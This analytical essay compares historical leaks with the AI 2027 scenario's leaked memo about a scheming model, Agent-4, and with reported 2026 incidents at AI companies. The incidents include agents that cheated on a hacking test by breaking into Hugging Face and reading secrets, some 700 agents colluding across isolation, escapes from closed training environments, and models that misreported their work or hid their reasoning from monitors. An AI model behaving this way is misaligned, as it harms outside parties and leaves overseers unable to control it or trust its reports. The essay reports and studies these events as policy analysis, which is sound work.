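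Exposing a broken law helps a leak change policy less than one might expect. Of the five cases, the wiretapping programme probably broke the clearest rule, yet it ended up with a new legal basis. The tobacco companies settled most of the states' cases without a verdict because the risk of losing was enough to make them pay, though a federal judge found in 2006 that they had committed fraud. The entry for the Pentagon Papers is "not clearly" because misleading the public about a war is not generally a crime. OpenBrain doesn't obviously break any law by using an AI with suspect goals on its own computers. It assured the President that its AIs were fully obedient, which turned out to be badly wrong, but it did so in August, before Agent-4 existed.

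Victims matter mostly because they can sue, testify and show the public who was harmed. The FBI had files on named people, and the states could add up what they had spent on medical care. Secrecy kept people whose calls the NSA had intercepted from proving it. Agent-4 has no victims in October 2027. Many people have lost their jobs to AI by then, but to other models. If the safety team is right, everyone on Earth is a potential victim, but no particular person has grounds to sue.

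The outcomes best fit the explanation that a leak changes policy when some institution has both the power and the motive to act on it. The state attorneys general could sue on their own authority, their states stood to gain billions, and voters liked to see them fight tobacco companies. Congress always had power over the FBI but gained the motive only after Hoover had died, Nixon had resigned and the 1974 elections had brought in many new Democrats. Congress could also have stopped the wiretapping programme, but many members wanted the surveillance to continue and none wanted to be blamed for a terrorist attack.

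The Oversight Committee has the power to stop Agent-4, but its motive is divided because company leaders sit on it and the officials fear both misalignment and China. Motive is the only entry in the last row that could differ between the two endings.

All five real leaks left enough time to act, although soldiers and smokers died in the meantime. Time made up for other missing conditions. For example, the FBI files were still good evidence when the Senate became interested in them four years later. A response to OpenBrain's memo can't wait that long, because Agent-5 is only a month away.

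The table is limited evidence, because anyone who chooses five conditions after learning how five cases ended will find one that fits. Some entries are also debatable. Congress arguably had a strong motive to act on wiretapping in 2008, but not the one reformers wanted. The "power and motive" condition also nearly restates the outcome unless the motive is visible beforehand, as it was with the states' medical bills.

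### Why famous leaks mislead

Famous leaks make reform look more common than it is, because people write books about leaks that brought down a programme or a president and forget most of the ones that changed nothing. Suppose newspapers publish 100 serious leaks and 10 of them lead to a reform. If people remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, then 8 of the 17 famous leaks, or 47%, led to a reform, compared with 10% of all the leaks published.

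Some leaks never become a newspaper story. Two of the three newspapers that received the FBI files handed them to the FBI, and the wiretapping story could easily have been held for longer than a year. There is also some bias in the other direction, because when the threat of exposure is enough to end an abuse, there may be no famous leak to count. The Church Committee found that many abuses ended only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. Hoover, for example, closed COINTELPRO before the public knew what the word meant.

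A reform that follows a leak may also have other causes. MuckRock credits the Media burglary with helping to bring about the Church Committee. The U.S. Senate Historical Office starts its account of the committee's origins with the Watergate investigation and Hersh's article, and doesn't mention the burglary. Johnson also gives the credit to the newspaper stories of late 1974.

The burglary clearly led to the exposure of COINTELPRO, because Stern was following up the stolen routing slip. Its link to the Senate's vote is weaker, since Hersh was writing about the CIA. But the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the Senate also told the committee to examine the FBI's domestic operations, and COINTELPRO became one of the committee's main subjects. The burglary probably had more influence on what the committee investigated than on the decision to create it.

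The other policy changes might also have happened without the leaks. Mississippi's lawyers were already planning their case in 1993, so the states might have sued without the leaked documents, though perhaps less successfully. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, a year after Haugen testified, but the European Commission had proposed it nine months before the leak. In AI 2027, the White House was already nervous and might have taken more control of OpenBrain without the leak, though probably not in time to hold a vote on Agent-4.

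## What followed when AI failures were exposed in 2025 and 2026

Several exposures of AI companies since August 2025 are the nearest real tests of what AI 2027 predicts, since the famous leaks of earlier decades were about wars, wiretaps and cigarettes. Some of these exposures began with a disclosure by the company, and others with an outside investigation or a leak to journalists.

### Meta's chatbot rules

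On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff which chatbot answers were acceptable. The rules, which Meta's lawyers, policy staff and engineers had approved, allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children when Reuters asked about them, before the article appeared. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after publication, and within two weeks 44 attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies. In September, parents told a Senate subcommittee how other companies' chatbots had harmed their children, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they protect young users. Meta retrained its chatbots to avoid romantic talk with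 teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

This leak got results unusually fast because it exposed a written rule allowing chatbots to flirt with children, which anyone could read and be disgusted by. Meta lost almost nothing by deleting the rule, and nobody argued that doing so would help China get ahead. The OpenBrain memo has none of these advantages, because it describes a suspected motive that OpenBrain can remove only by giving up its best AI.

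### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face became public without a leak. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had found an intrusion. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led staff to AI agents that were taking a hacking test, and on 20 July staff linked them to the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report.

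The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for help on other companies' systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

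OpenAI also published facts that made it look careless. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for this kind of cheating. The company deserves some credit for admitting this, but Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion, so OpenAI had little reason to expect its own part to stay secret.

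### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Until then, people had thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

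OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, which show agents joining the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenBrain's researchers have nothing comparable for Agent-4, which doesn't think in words.

But OpenAI set the period the investigators examined, kept its own response to the incident out of scope, and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes any important removals. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits it knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

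METR has since asked for inquiries that independent researchers lead or review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already counted 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised and apparently deceptive actions on the internet during one of the institute's own routine tests, according to Liu (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

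### Two pauses and a cancelled model

OpenAI took the research model behind the attack out of use and quarantined its weights. It also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then let this work resume job by job. For two weeks it halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI described these measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued.

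The delay had another cause besides the attack. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules, which require stronger safeguards at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the breach. Some of the work on Astra would probably have stopped even if Hugging Face had never noticed the attack.

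The second pause was broader. On 20 September, another research model reached the live internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI abandoned that training run, and then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, writes that the pause came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

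OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of eleven days, which starts from the incident on 20 September. If the wider halt began on the 25th, as Condon's account suggests, it lasted about six days. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to think training might still be suspended.

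On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model planned for October. The Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and reporting on its work. She added that the company wants its internal development to be safe too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

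Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation and, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and developers can use the model, and OpenAI cut the price for developers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the safeguards against hacking enough to hinder some legitimate security research. OpenAI rates the model "critical" for cybersecurity. It is also the company's first public model rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up further AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

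| What OpenAI stopped | How long it stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks | resumed with more security and monitoring |
| Its largest planned training run | still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment first |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days | resumed on 1 October without internet access |
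| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | for good | GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later |

OpenAI alone decided when to end each of these stops. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Liu mentions commenters who had doubted the first pause for similar reasons. They suspected that a "safety pause" could become an excuse for a disappointing training run, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was one.

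### What the leaks added

On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported on emails that two employees had sent to top executives months before the attack. They wrote that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. In the full article, which DT Next reprinted, an OpenAI spokesman said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

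OpenAI had already admitted that it missed warning signs. The Times reported that executives had also received warnings and put the release schedule first. Its report is the closest real parallel to the safety team's appeal at OpenBrain.

The story can't have caused the pause or the cancellation, since OpenAI had already announced both when it appeared. It also didn't noticeably prolong the pause. Frontier training resumed two days later, the same day news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers.

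Axios published *AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release* on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the sources said that some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests. Some staff wanted their employers to stop training new models.

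This is closer than the emails to what the OpenBrain memo alleges, but it is weaker evidence because the sources are anonymous and readers can't check which model did what. Also, an AI that conceals its reasoning to score better on a test may have no plan beyond the test.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied mildly, and neither announced a new halt. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down even when that was costly, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

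According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. This is less cautious than it sounds, because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 the same way. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same objection to Axios, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### What governments did

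President Trump's position hardly changed. After meeting China's leader Xi Jinping in late September, he agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and would stay ahead. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that he also called the industry's talk of a slowdown a "HOAX". The White House did invite AI executives to a meeting, where they promised to police themselves. Common Dreams reports that Trump described the promise as "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

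Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to pause the development of advanced AI. Representative Ro Khanna wanted at least a temporary ban on AI that improves itself without meaningful human input, and Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring AI companies to have a public charter to operate. None of these proposals has become law, and none of the sponsors belonged to the party that controlled Congress. After the Axios story, Casar said the public should hear directly from the worried employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year.

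State officials were quicker to use existing powers, as they had been with the tobacco companies. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. These steps may lead to a lawsuit, but they don't restrict what OpenAI can train or use.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher rules. Australia can set conditions for selling AI to Australians, but it has little control over what OpenAI does in an American datacenter.

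### What the industry asked for

The strongest calls for restraint came from inside the industry. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) connects the letter to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" for all companies, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

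Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turned this into proposals for a law. Leading companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their offices. The government could block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

If OpenBrain had been required to wait even 60 days before letting Agent-4 work on its successor, the memo would have leaked before that work began, and the Oversight Committee would have voted on whether to allow it.

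Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company was asking for rules that would serve its own interests. The charge has some basis, since large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. But the waiting period and the power to block training would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so it could shut out competitors this way only by accepting heavy restrictions itself. Whether the rules would serve Anthropic's interests is also a separate question from whether they would make AI safer.

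### How this compares with AI 2027

OpenAI's second pause is the best evidence against the scenario's race ending. For several days, the company stopped its own staff from using its most capable models with tools, although no official had ordered it to and rivals were close behind. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team asks for roughly this kind of pause, and the Oversight Committee refuses. Anthropic also suspended some cyber tests and high-risk training in August and later resumed most of that work, according to *Axios* (2026).

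The pauses were short, however. Even if OpenAI had stopped everything for two weeks in the summer and another eleven days in September, that would have used up only about 40% of OpenBrain's two-month lead. OpenAI could also repair its security and go back to the same kind of training, whereas OpenBrain loses its best AI in the slowdown ending.

OpenAI also reacted to harm that had already happened, whereas OpenBrain's researchers have to infer a danger. This difference seems to have mattered a great deal. Executives told employees who warned about poor monitoring before the attack that testing had to go on, but OpenAI quarantined a model and halted training after agents had broken into another company. Nobody disputed that the attack had happened, and investigators could read the reasoning behind it. The contrast supports AI 2027's view that leaders who want to continue can dismiss inconclusive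 evidence, and it suggests that a memo like OpenBrain's would not be enough to stop them.

The scenario looks too pessimistic about secrecy. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own failure, and Anthropic, Google and Meta revealed that their models had attacked outside systems, whereas the scenario's OpenBrain voluntarily reveals nothing of this kind. But the companies chose what to disclose and when. Report, summarising Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, many of them not yet public, and Australia did not hear about the Medicare incident for about three months. Companies may also find it easier to admit to a break-in that a victim can report than to a suspicion about a model nobody outside has heard of.

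Because the incidents involved several companies, nobody could blame them all on one reckless laboratory, though Kokotajlo came close. He told the Times that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, citing its poor security and sloppy training, but added that the others weren't much better. The spread of incidents strengthened the case for common rules, but it also let each company argue that its rivals would continue if it stopped alone. That excuse is weaker for OpenBrain in AI 2027 because the company leads its American rivals.

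AI 2027 predicted the White House's main argument almost exactly. Trump gave reporters the same reason for not stopping that persuades the President in the scenario's race ending. But the real executives were asking for limits, at least in public, while he dismissed them. As Wright points out, they also kept training more powerful models, so it is hard to know how much they would give up if a government imposed the limits they asked for.

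The scenario's government takes much more control within weeks of the leak than the real government has. More than four months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the federal government had a promise from the companies but no comparable power over how they used AI internally. This makes the slowdown ending in particular less plausible, because it depends on officials having a vote. A scheming AI that is better at research than any human might frighten the White House into acting faster, but nothing in the response to the 2026 incidents shows that it would. Congress, however, has been slow to act, as AI 2027 would lead readers to expect.

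None of the AIs in these incidents matched Agent-4. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were cheating on a test, got in each other's way, and left behind tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. OpenAI could shut away the model responsible and carry on with others. OpenBrain would lose far more by stopping Agent-4, and proof against it would be much harder to get. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".
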